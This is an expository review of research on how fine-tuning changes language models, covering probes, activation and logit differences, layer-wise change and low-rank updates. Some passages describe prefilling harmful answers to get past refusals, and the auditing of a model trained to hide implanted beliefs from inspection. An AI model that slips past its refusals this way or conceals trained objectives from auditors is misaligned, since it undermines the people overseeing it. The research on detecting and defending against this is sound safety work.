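Chat models rarely refuse once they have started a harmful answer, and their predictions at that point are close to the base model's. This could mean that the model no longer represents the text as harmful, or that it still does but the representation no longer affects what it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations by inserting template tokens partway through a response.

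They used the assistant header, the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. For 30,000 harmless and harmful conversations, they stopped the response every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens, and recorded activations at the last token of the response so far and at a header token inserted after it. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to tell harmful responses from harmless ones.

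The probes were more than 99.5% accurate on header tokens across several model families, but substantially less accurate on the last ordinary token. The word "assistant" in the header often worked best, and any header token worked much better than a line break. In two-dimensional plots for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful and harmless responses were mixed at the start and separated more clearly as the response grew.

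A second experiment tested whether the model can act on this information. At regular intervals, Zhang and colleagues inserted the header and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. They ended the response there if the new tokens contained a refusal, and otherwise discarded those tokens. The table compares this method with stopping whenever the probe detects harm, and with training on refusals placed midway through harmful answers, as Qi and colleagues had proposed. It gives the share of harmful requests that Gemma-2-9b refused, or that the probe stopped, after the researchers had supplied 500 tokens of a harmful answer.

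| Method | AdvBench requests | HEx-PHI requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Training on midway refusals | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Inserted header, model continues | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Inserted header, probe decides | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The probe also stopped nearly all harmful answers at 2,500 tokens, and it intervened on at most 1.8% of questions in eight harmless sets. Inserting the header raised the refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to over 95% with 500 tokens supplied. Without the header, the rate was below 25% with only 100 tokens supplied.

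The gap between the two header methods was largest in models with weaker safety training. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe still detected nearly all harmful answers, but the model refused less reliably after an inserted header. Further fine-tuning had a similar effect. After 1,000 steps of training on ordinary instructions, the probe on Gemma-2 still caught more than 99% of harmful answers at 100 tokens, while the version trained on midway refusals fell from 90% to 10% after 50 such steps.

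These results suggest that safety alignment is shallow more in how the model behaves than in whether it represents a response as harmful. The model can represent a response as harmful hundreds of tokens in and still continue writing it. Inserting a header probably changes the model's behaviour because it starts a new assistant turn, which is where safety training taught the model to refuse, according to Qi and colleagues.

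It is less clear how much of the recognition comes from safety training. The harmful text is already in the prefix when the probe reads the activations, and any competent language model would represent what that text is about. Running the same probes on base models would show how much fine-tuning adds. The refusals after an inserted header, however, show the chat model acting on the information without a probe.

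### Traces of narrow fine-tuning in unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also change activations on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 "model organisms", which are models trained to have a known, unusual property. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give bad advice on a topic such as finance or medicine. Another six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers.

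The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, assumes no knowledge of the training data.

1. Run the models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activation from the tuned model's for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences over all samples, which gives one vector $\bar\delta_j$ for each position $j$.
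4. Convert each vector into words, by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token and recording which tokens it predicts.
5. Add a scaled version of the vector to the tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and compare the answers with its normal ones.

For the model fine-tuned to favor cats, the predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about cat coffee. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model.

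The team then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. Another model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5, giving a 2 for identifying the broad topic and higher grades for specific details. Some agents could also prompt the original and tuned models.

| Information given to the agent | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
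|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Positions after the first five tokens, up to about the 128th, also contained some information about the topic, though generally less. The models were reading web text, so this pattern is not comparable to the decline in divergence over the course of a response.

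The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they ran both models side by side and replaced the tuned model's activation along the direction $\bar\delta$ with the original model's:

$$h' = P h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

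The matrix $P$ projects onto $\bar\delta$, and $I - P$ keeps everything else. The replacement worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. In the Qwen and Llama models, it improved predictions on ordinary web text, as the overfitting explanation implies. In Gemma, it slightly worsened predictions on web text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces, as expected. One web sample for every ten training examples was enough to reduce them substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Two of the three models still learned most of the false facts, but the third, Llama 3.2 1B, lost its traces quickly and also learned the facts less well.

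### Finding traces in the output logits

That test shows only that mixing hides the training topic from this one method. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) recovered more of the topic from the output logits, using the same kinds of models and the same agent test. At each position in a set of web texts, its method subtracts the original model's logit for each vocabulary token from the tuned model's. It selects the tokens whose logits rose most, typically 100, then counts how often it selects each token across all positions.

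Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio tested, up to two web samples per training example, and agents given Diff Mining's results scored higher. The trace of fine-tuning had become too weak to dominate an average activation, but it was still present in the model's predictions.

Logits can reveal changes that would not show in the model's writing. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" after an unrelated sentence from one in ten million to one in 100,000. The word's logit rises by about 4.6 relative to the other tokens, which could easily be among the largest increases. But the model would still almost never write it there, and the increase adds less than 0.0001 to the KL divergence. Methods that discard improbable tokens, as the main measurements in *Sparse but Critical* did, would miss the change.

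Kocher and colleagues also separated the effects of training on multiple topics by grouping tokens that rose in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about baking and Python comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, another contained coding words, and a third contained mostly all-caps fragments from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

A harder test of Diff Mining used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, one belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and "Chocolate" was among the top tokens. The results also depended on the choice of text, as Spanish text brought up colour words linked to a belief about answers in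 Spanish.

These matches are easier to make when the answers are known. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to examine code in that programming language, but not that the hidden belief concerns a particular way of writing it. A broad token such as "math" is even weaker evidence.

### Narrow training and broad post-training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cautions against using narrowly fine-tuned model organisms as stand-ins for ordinary post-training. Under the same method, broad chat tuning left little or no trace, and adaptation to a specialist domain fell in between. This is the expected result if the traces come from overfitting to a single topic, because chat training covers many topics and constantly representing any one of them would not help. A technique that easily finds the hidden property of a narrowly trained model may therefore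 fail on a broadly trained one.

Finding no trace of broad tuning is weaker evidence that it changes activations only slightly. The Activation Difference Lens averages over ordinary web text, which contains no chat template. If much of the change from chat tuning appears at template tokens, or only in response to certain kinds of request, this average will not show it. The crosscoder learned many chat-specific features partly because its training text included conversations.

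Some commercial fine-tuning is also narrow. Training a model only on database queries or insurance letters is closer to training the model organisms than to general chat tuning, so strong traces of the data would not be surprising. The Llama model with hidden beliefs is a more realistic test for auditing because its training was more varied and included deliberate concealment, although researchers still chose and implanted every belief.

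The crosscoder and the Activation Difference Lens both read activations at a single middle layer, so they can show at which tokens the activations differ but not which layers produced the difference.

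## Which layers change, and which layers carry the new behaviour?

Some researchers measure how far each layer's activations or weights move during fine-tuning, and they mostly find the largest changes near the output. Others copy, undo or restrict the change at particular layers and see how this affects the behaviour. They often find that the middle layers contribute most to the new behaviour, though not consistently.

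### Two measures of change at a layer

Subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's can overstate how much fine-tuning changed a layer. If training rotated all of a layer's activations together and the next layer's weights rotated to match, every activation would differ but the model would behave exactly as before. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance are unaffected by such rotations.

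Both compare two tables of numbers. Each row of table $X$ is the base model's activation for one test text at the chosen layer, and the matching row of table $Y$ is the tuned model's activation for the same text. Studies usually average over the tokens of each text to get one row, which discards any difference between token positions. They also centre each table by subtracting its average row from every row.

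CKA uses the dot product of every pair of rows within each table. These dot products form the matrices $K_X = XX^{\top}$ and $K_Y = YY^{\top}$, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle K_X, K_Y \rangle}{\|K_X\|_F\,\|K_Y\|_F}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the texts in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

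Procrustes distance scales both tables to a Frobenius norm of one, rotates $Y$ to fit $X$ as closely as possible, and measures what remains:

$$\Delta_P = \min_R \|X - YR\|_F$$

Here $R$ is any rotation or reflection. The distance runs from 0 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

Suppose the base model's activations for four texts are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and fine-tuning triples the first coordinate. CKA falls from 1 to 0.78, and the Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.46. If fine-tuning had rotated all four activations by 90 degrees or doubled every coordinate, neither measure would have changed.

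CKA and Procrustes distance are computed on centred activations, so neither would show a change if fine-tuning added the same vector to the activations for every text. The traces of narrow fine-tuning that Minder and colleagues found were average shifts of this kind, so a study that relied only on these two measures could miss them.

### Change rises towards the output

In *What Happens to BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly changed the top layers of BERT, a small language model from 2018. However, fine-tuning it to analyse grammatical structure changed most of the network.

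*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested this pattern much more widely, with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Two of the models, Mamba and RWKV, are not transformers. All runs used text from Wikipedia. Some continued ordinary next-token prediction, while others used contrastive learning, which trains a model to produce similar activations for two versions of the same sentence and dissimilar activations for different sentences.

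Billa measured the change at seven depths, from 10% of the way through the network to the last layer, on 290 short inputs. If a straight line fitted to the seven values has a positive slope, the change increases towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs that did not use the control described below. The exception was a contrastive run on CodeGen, a small code model, with a slope of −0.03. Repeating some runs with other random seeds also gave positive slopes, as did replacing the test inputs with random Wikipedia sentences.

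The change was much more concentrated in some models than in others. The last layer accounted for 98% of the CKA change summed over the seven depths in GPT-2, but 47% in the smallest Pythia model and 41% in BERT-base. The slope also tended to be steeper for objectives further from pretraining. In GPT-2, it averaged 0.47 for continued next-token prediction and 0.87 for SimCSE, a contrastive method.

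### Equalizing the size of the updates

Gradients pass back through the network from the output, so the last layers might change most simply because they take larger steps. Billa's standard recipe made this more likely by lowering the learning rate 5% with each layer further from the output, so the first layer's rate in a 12-layer model was about 57% of the last layer's. Runs with one learning rate for all layers also had positive slopes, but their layers could still take steps of different sizes.

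To remove these differences, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each training step:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + \tau\,\frac{\|W_{\text{old}}\|}{\|U\|}\,U, \qquad \tau = 0.001$$

$U$ is the update that the optimizer proposes for the layer. Suppose two layers both have weights of norm 50. An early-layer update of norm 0.01 is 0.0002 of the weight norm, so the control multiplies it by five. A late-layer update of norm 0.1 is 0.002 of the weight norm, so the control halves it. Both updates keep their directions.

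If change rose towards the output only because of unequal steps, the control would flatten every profile. The table shows some of the Procrustes slopes.

| Model | Objective | Ordinary training | Equal relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | Next token | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | Next token | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |
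| BERT-base | Masked words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2 medium | SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | SimCSE | 0.418 | −0.106 |

GPT-2's slope for next-token prediction became steeper, so larger steps in late layers cannot be what produced it. Pythia's slope disappeared, which is what one would expect if larger steps were the main cause there. (The two BERT runs are not fully comparable, because ordinary training made three passes through the data and the controlled run made one.)

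Billa links the difference to how the layers are built. In GPT-2, OPT and BERT, each layer's MLP block reads the output of its attention block. In Pythia and CodeGen, both blocks read the same input and the layer adds their outputs. The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 controlled runs with the first design and in 3 of 8 with the second, and one of those three slopes was only 0.018. This distinction did not hold at a larger size. After the same number of training steps, the slope for next-token prediction was 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.099 in OPT-1.3B, the reverse of the order in the small models. Each of these two slopes comes from a single run.

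Billa's explanation is that, in contrastive training, the early layers of next-token models receive almost no gradient. Scaling their tiny updates up to the standard size then mostly adds noise to those layers, which can cancel or reverse the slope. In those runs, the control therefore evens out update sizes across layers but also introduces noise.

The control is also an imperfect test of gradient size. All the runs used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a layer with gradients ten times larger doesn't take steps ten times larger. The control removes any remaining difference in relative step size, whatever its source. It equalizes the size of each step but not the total movement. Ten thousand steps in random directions, each 0.001 of a layer's norm, mostly cancel and move the layer by about 10% of its norm, while steps of the same size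 in a consistent direction would move it many times further.

A positive slope that remains after the control could arise even if every layer's weights changed equally, because the effects would build up through the network. The slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that late layers have a special role in learning. Making random weight changes of equal size in every layer would show how much of the slope this build-up explains.

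The study is by a single author, most of its models have fewer than 400 million parameters, and none of its runs used instruction tuning or RLHF. It shows that layers closer to the output change more under many kinds of training, and that unequal step sizes explain this pattern in some small models but not in others. How much unequal step sizes contribute to the pattern in current assistants is still unknown.

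### Training only the middle layers

Billa also tested whether the layers that change most are the best ones to train. Billa placed LoRA updates at the layers with the most change, at randomly chosen layers, or at all layers with a lower rank, keeping the number of trainable weights about the same. On BERT-base's original task of predicting masked words, training the layers with the most change did worst, with a final loss of 2.440, compared with 2.305 for random layers and 2.257 for all layers. In Mamba, where more of the change falls in the last layer, training the layers with the most change beat training random layers in five of six comparisons. Training all the layers was still usually best.

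In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied how much each layer changes and how much it matters in models closer to ordinary assistants. They compared the base versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, with public versions that had received SFT but no preference tuning.

The late layers again changed most. In the 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 in most layers but rose above 12 over the last five. CKA ignores shifts in the average, so this distance is separate evidence of late change. A CKA of 0.94 is still high, so the last layer kept most of the base model's arrangement of the test texts.

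Zhao and colleagues did their own fine-tuning and calculated the Frobenius norm of the change in each layer's attention matrices. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the norm was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose from the midpoint onward, to more than 0.10 at the end. This measure leaves out the MLP matrices, which hold most of the weights, and doesn't adjust for differences in the size of the original matrices.

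They also applied the model's output step to each layer's activations to see how early the model could predict the next token. In the largest model, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was below 5% for the first 50 layers and rose above 60% within the last 14. They link this rise to adaptation to the task. But the output step is designed for the last layer's activations, so it can fail on an earlier layer that already holds the relevant information in another form. The result is therefore better evidence of where a model turns its activations into words than of where fine-tuning taught it something.

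Next, they replaced blocks of layers in one model with the same layers from the other. Putting tuned layers into the 13-billion-parameter base model lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001 for the first fifth of the network and 0.002 for the last fifth, and raised it by 0.003 for the middle. The direction was similar across several models and tests, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence. MMLU is also a poor test of what SFT adds, because the base model already does about as well as the tuned one.

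The clearest evidence comes from training only some of a model's layers. Zhao and colleagues divided each OLMo 2 model into five equal groups of layers and trained LoRA updates in selected groups, with roughly the same number of trainable weights each time. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best group of layers | Layers in that group |
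|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 37.5% | Second fifth |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | 30% | Second to fourth fifths |
| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | 32% | Second and third fifths |

Training only the first or last fifth of the layers worked poorly. Training the first fifth gave 22% for the 13B model and 25% for the 32B model. Training the last fifth gave 13.5% for the 1B model, compared with 19% for LoRA in all layers. The layers whose activations changed most were therefore a poor choice as the only layers to train.

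The 9.5-point gain for the 7B model is large, but the evidence for a general rule is weaker. Zhao and colleagues tried several combinations and the best one differed between models, so the winning scores probably include some luck. The two larger models gained about three points, which would be within the range of chance on 1,000 test problems, the sample size used for several other measurements. The 32B model also scored below the 7B model, which suggests that the training recipe or the scoring held the larger models back. The paper calls the 7B model's best group of layers "upper-middle", but its own labels place the group 20 to 40% of the way from the input, below the midpoint.

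A finer division gave a similar pattern on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic statements. Training one tenth of the 13B model's layers at a time gave an accuracy of 45.0% for the first tenth, 47.7% for the fifth and 38.2% for the last. The main result was the poor accuracy from training the last tenth, since the fifth, which was the best, was only slightly better than the first.

Zhao and colleagues propose that new information overwrites old features in the late layers but combines with existing knowledge in the middle ones. As evidence, they report that training only the middle layers changed the model's ability to predict other text the least. On one set of text, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 14.54 after training the middle layers, 14.65 after training the last layers and 14.70 after training all of them. These differences are about 1%, so they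 only slightly support such a broad explanation.

### Learning which weight changes to keep

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, used an optimizer to search for the changes that matter, instead of testing blocks of layers chosen in advance. Their method, ILA, counts each weight matrix as a layer. Llama-2-7B has 225 of these matrices, seven in each of its 32 transformer layers and one at the output.

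1. Fine-tune the model, usually with LoRA, until the loss is stable.
2. Freeze all the weights and multiply the change in each matrix by a number $\gamma_i$ between 0 and 1, so that $W_i = W_i^{\text{base}} + \gamma_i\,\Delta W_i$.
3. Adjust the numbers to minimize the loss on the fine-tuning data.
4. Rank the matrices by $\gamma_i$ and label the top 75% important.

If $\gamma_i$ is close to zero, undoing the change in that matrix does little harm. The method doesn't determine how many matrices are important, because Shi and colleagues set the 75% cut-off themselves.

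They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on three instruction datasets and compared the sets of important matrices by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Within each model, the similarity between datasets was 0.89 to 0.93. This agreement is strong, though less so than the figures suggest, because two random sets of this size would have a similarity of about 0.60. At a similarity of 0.90, about 47 of the 56 matrices labelled unimportant are the same for both datasets, against 14 expected by chance.

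Repeating the training with a different random seed gave similarities of 0.91 to 0.92, so switching datasets changed the ranking little more than changing the seed did. Shi and colleagues conclude that models learn similar abilities from the datasets. The ranking could also reflect a property of the pretrained network, such as which matrices LoRA can use easily, whatever the training data. The similarity between Llama and Mistral was only 0.70, not far above chance, so there is little sign that different models share a ranking.

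They then trained Llama-2-7B again with about a quarter of the matrices frozen. In separate control runs, they froze the same number of matrices at random, at the start of the network, or at its end. GPT-4o scored the MT-Bench answers.

| Matrices frozen | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.58% | 3.98 |
| Least important by ILA | 45.78% | 4.15 |
| Random (two draws) | 44.23%, 43.98% | 3.96, 3.89 |
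| First | 44.02% | 3.71 |
| Last | 44.61% | 3.99 |

Freezing the last matrices barely lowered the scores on these two tests, while freezing the first ones lowered the conversation score. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues that training does not matter most at the end of the network, where change is usually largest. However, ILA's gains over training everything are small, and MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

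Training a small share of the matrices was also enough to learn most of the behaviour. For Mistral-7B, training the top 10% of matrices gave an MT-Bench score of 4.39 and training the top 30% gave 4.75, while applying LoRA to all of them gave 4.68. Like other results from restricted training, this is evidence only that these matrices can learn the behaviour.

The same method gave similar results for reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the matrices found important with one set of worked solutions had a similarity of nearly 0.86 to those found with another. Freezing the least important quarter raised accuracy on AIME from 13.33% to 16.67%, but on a 30-problem test that is one extra correct answer.

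### Copying one layer's activations

Activation patching tests layers without further training. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) used it on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and Meta's instruction-tuned version of it. The data were 80 prompts from an Anthropic collection, each with one response that human judges preferred and one they rejected.

Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations into the base model one layer at a time and recorded how much the score for each pair of responses rose. The score is the model's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. The gain was concentrated around layer 8, in the middle of the network, and early and late layers had little effect. Copying in random noise or the base model's own activations had almost no effect. Copying the base model's activations into the tuned model changed little.

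These controls make random disturbance an unlikely explanation, but the pattern is hard to interpret. If a patch replaces a layer's activations at every token, as the description suggests, the layers above it receive only the patched activations. A patch at layer 8 then joins the tuned model's lower half to the base model's upper half, and a patch at the last layer reproduces the tuned model almost exactly. A small effect at the last layer would therefore mean that the tuned model scores about the same as the base model. The peak at layer 8 would then come from mixing the two models and would not measure part of what tuning added.

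Chaudhury's second analysis used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the gain for each pair from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 received a non-zero coefficient, which Chaudhury treats as confirmation. But the coefficient was negative (−0.18), so pairs with a larger distance at layer 8 gained less from patching. Distances at neighbouring layers are also probably correlated, and LASSO often keeps one of several correlated variables and drops the rest, even if they are almost as informative.

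A third test reduced the tuned activations at layer 9 to their four strongest directions before copying them. The average score was 161.6, against 160.3 with the full activations, so four directions were enough for nearly the whole effect. The paper gives the share of variation in those directions as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another, so it is unclear how much the reduction removed. Because the test only covered activations, it doesn't show whether the weight change itself has low rank.

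Chaudhury acknowledges that one pair of models is a narrow basis for the title's claim. The paper also describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned in the text but as a DPO model in a figure, so the effect can't be attributed to preference tuning in particular. This study provides the weakest evidence of those that point to the middle layers.

### The neurons that safety training changes

In an earlier study, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for individual neurons (entries of the vector inside an MLP step) instead of whole layers. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on ordinary conversations by SFT, then on harmlessness judgements by DPO. Their training method learns only a multiplier for each neuron and leaves the original weights unchanged.

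For each neuron, they measured how much its activation differed between the SFT and DPO models while reading the same responses to 200 prompts. They then tested the neurons with the largest differences in a procedure that repeats for every output token:

1. Run the DPO model on the text so far and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the SFT model on the same text with those activations copied in.
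3. Add the patched model's next token to the text.

The 20,000 neurons with the largest differences restored over 90% of the DPO model's safety performance. They make up 5.7% of all neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The same number of random neurons, drawn from the same layers in the same proportions, had no effect. When Chen and colleagues moved down the ranking to neurons with smaller differences, the effect faded quickly.

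The table shows a separate model's safety scores for responses to 200 requests from the BeaverTails benchmark. Lower scores mean safer responses.

| Model | After SFT | SFT with neurons copied in | After DPO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma-7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Gemma's patched score is 93% of its DPO score, but the patch closed only 81% of the gap between the SFT and DPO scores. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the patch closed 71 to 82% of the gap in the three models. Patching the base models instead of the SFT models closed 63 to 67% of the gap on BeaverTails. The neurons clearly matter for safety, but the 90% figure comes from the most favourable comparison.

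In Llama-2 and Mistral, the selected neurons were spread over many layers but were most common in the late ones. In Gemma, they were concentrated in the first and last layers. Selecting neurons by how much they changed may favour late layers, because differences accumulate from layer to layer. But random neurons drawn from the same layers as a control had no effect, so layer alone did not explain the selected neurons' effect.

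In Chen and colleagues' study of safety training, the neurons that changed most also mattered most, whereas in Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments, grafting the weights that moved furthest worked poorly. The training method may explain part of this difference, because it could only turn neurons up or down, so anything the model learned had to appear as changes in their activations. Chen and colleagues note that the effect of ordinary full fine-tuning on these neurons is unknown.

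### Why late layers can change most without mattering most

A change in the middle of a network can grow as it passes through later layers. Suppose fine-tuning alters only layer 10 of a 20-layer model, which now adds a signal of size 1 when a request is harmful. The ten later layers keep their original weights, but each responds to the signal by adding 0.2 in the same direction. The activations of the original and fine-tuned models then differ by 1 at layer 10 and by 3 at layer 20. The difference is largest at layer 20, but restoring the original weights of layer 10 would remove it entirely.

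This doesn't explain why the late layers' weights also tend to change more, as Zhao and colleagues found for attention. They may change more because late layers turn activations into particular words. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of its examples, including phrasing that doesn't affect whether a mathematics answer is correct. Late weights could therefore change a lot to match the phrasing while contributing little to the score. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

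Changes in later layers can also depend on changes in earlier ones, as in Zhou's experiments with models split in half. Training only the last layers would fail if they depended on outputs that the earlier layers had never learned to produce.

The experiments also test different things. Restricted training tests whether the chosen layers can learn the behaviour, ILA's masks test whether changes to particular layers are necessary for it, and patching tests whether they are sufficient. The tasks differed too, and mathematics, conversation, human preferences and safety may each rely on different parts of the network.

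Overall, the evidence does not support a simple rule for which layers matter most. The layers that change most are not reliably the most important, and training only the last layers usually works badly. We can be much less certain that the middle layers are generally the most important. That claim rests mainly on the restricted training of OLMo 2, whereas the safety neurons were mostly in the late layers of two models and in the first and last layers of a third.

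### Finding information and changing it

Developers often want to know which layers matter so that they can edit or train them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores information helps them do so. It studied facts learned in pretraining, such as the language a person speaks, not behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

The researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate a fact. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject, so the model could no longer complete the sentence correctly. They then restored the original activations in one layer at a time. A layer appeared to carry the fact if restoring it brought back the right answer. Earlier work had used such results to justify editing the MLP weights of middle layers.

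Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and found essentially no relationship between the success of an edit and the tracing result for the same fact and layer. An edit could replace a fact at a layer where tracing had found little sign of it, and some layers were better to edit than others, whatever the fact. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing helped to predict success in only one of these, and even there the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

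The residual stream helps explain why an edit can work at a layer other than the one tracing identifies. Suppose layer 6 writes "French" into the stream as a person's language. An editor could change layer 6, but could also change layer 12 so that it adds a stronger signal for "Spanish", which would work even though the original fact is still in layer 6. Tracing finds the activations that carry the existing answer, but an edit can work at any layer where a change can make the model produce a different one.

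Even if patching showed that refusal depends on layer 8, a developer who wanted to strengthen refusal might do better by training layer 12, or several layers together. Zhao and colleagues and Shi and colleagues trained the candidate layers and measured the result, so their experiments are more useful for choosing which layers to train than patching or change profiles.

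## Are the weight changes of fine-tuning low-rank?

Training only the middle layers limits which matrices can change. Another restriction lets every matrix change, but only in a few independent directions, so each weight change $\Delta W$ has low rank. This often works well, which is evidence that a low-rank $\Delta W$ is enough to produce the new behaviour. It has also encouraged the broader view that fine-tuning is a low-rank change to a model's weights, which includes the claim that ordinary fine-tuning, with no limit on rank, produces a low-rank $\Delta W$. As with BitFit, success under a restriction is not evidence for what happens without it.

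### Random subspaces and LoRA

In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta studied how few numbers fine-tuning has to adjust. Their method treats all of a model's weights as one long list $\theta$ and restricts the change to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $z$ is a short list of $d$ numbers. Training adjusts only $z$. The smallest $d$ that reaches a chosen share of full fine-tuning's performance is the task's intrinsic dimension. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, describes their finding that fine-tuning works in a small random subspace as the idea behind LoRA.

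Fine-tuning can have a small intrinsic dimension even when its weight changes have full rank. With $d = 1$, training only determines how far the weights move along one random direction in the space of all weights. Moving along that direction changes every entry of every matrix by a random amount, and a matrix of random entries almost always has full rank.

LoRA limits the rank of each weight change. At rank one, it trains 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. Across all of Llama-3-8B, rank-one LoRA still trains at least 3 million numbers.

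### Training 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with TinyLoRA, which limits both the rank of the weight change and the number of trained values. It works as follows for each weight matrix $W$.

1. Compute the SVD of the pretrained $W$ and keep its two strongest pieces. This gives a matrix $U$ with two columns, a 2 by 2 diagonal matrix $S$ and a matrix $V^{\top}$ with two rows.
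2. Draw one or more random 2 by 2 matrices $P_1, \dots, P_u$ and fix them.
3. Train only the numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$ in
$$W' = W + U S \left(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\right) V^{\top}$$
4. To save more, use the same numbers for several matrices.

The change to each matrix $W$ has a rank of at most two and only recombines the two strongest directions that $W$ already has. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 such matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. In the smallest version to attract attention, 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, determine the changes to all 196 matrices.

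After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this model answered 91% of problems correctly with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same numbers of trained parameters reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues estimate that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

It is unclear how much the 13 numbers added, because the paper gives two scores for the model before training. The text gives 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. A table gives 88.2%, which rises to 91.8% with the 13 numbers, a gain of 3.6 points. The models in the table were trained on harder problems, and their starting scores came from the SimpleRL developers, so differences in testing may explain part of the discrepancy.

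The harder benchmarks in the same table leave more room for improvement. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before training | 196 numbers | About 100,000 numbers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 53.2% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 43.7% | 55.0% | 59.5% |

Using 196 numbers recovered 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning for the instruction-tuned model, but only 29% for the mathematics model. The size of the change needed therefore depends heavily on the starting model.

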